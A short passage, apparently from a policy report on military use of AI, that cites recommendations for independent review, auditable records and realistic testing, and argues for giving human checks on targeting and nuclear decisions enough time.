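| Using nuclear weapons | Leaders decide, after people have checked the warning | Nobody can undo a mistake |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, records that auditors can check, and tests of how people actually use the software before armed forces rely on AI for high-risk decisions. The tests should include outdated maps and false data, since a system that works well with accurate data may fail badly when the data is wrong.

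Officials should also settle these arrangements before a crisis and require senior approval to loosen them, because giving machines more freedom may look like an easy way to show resolve. They should calculate how much time each human check gets. An officer who has to approve 60 targets an hour has one minute for each, which is too little to find out that a building on the list has become a school.
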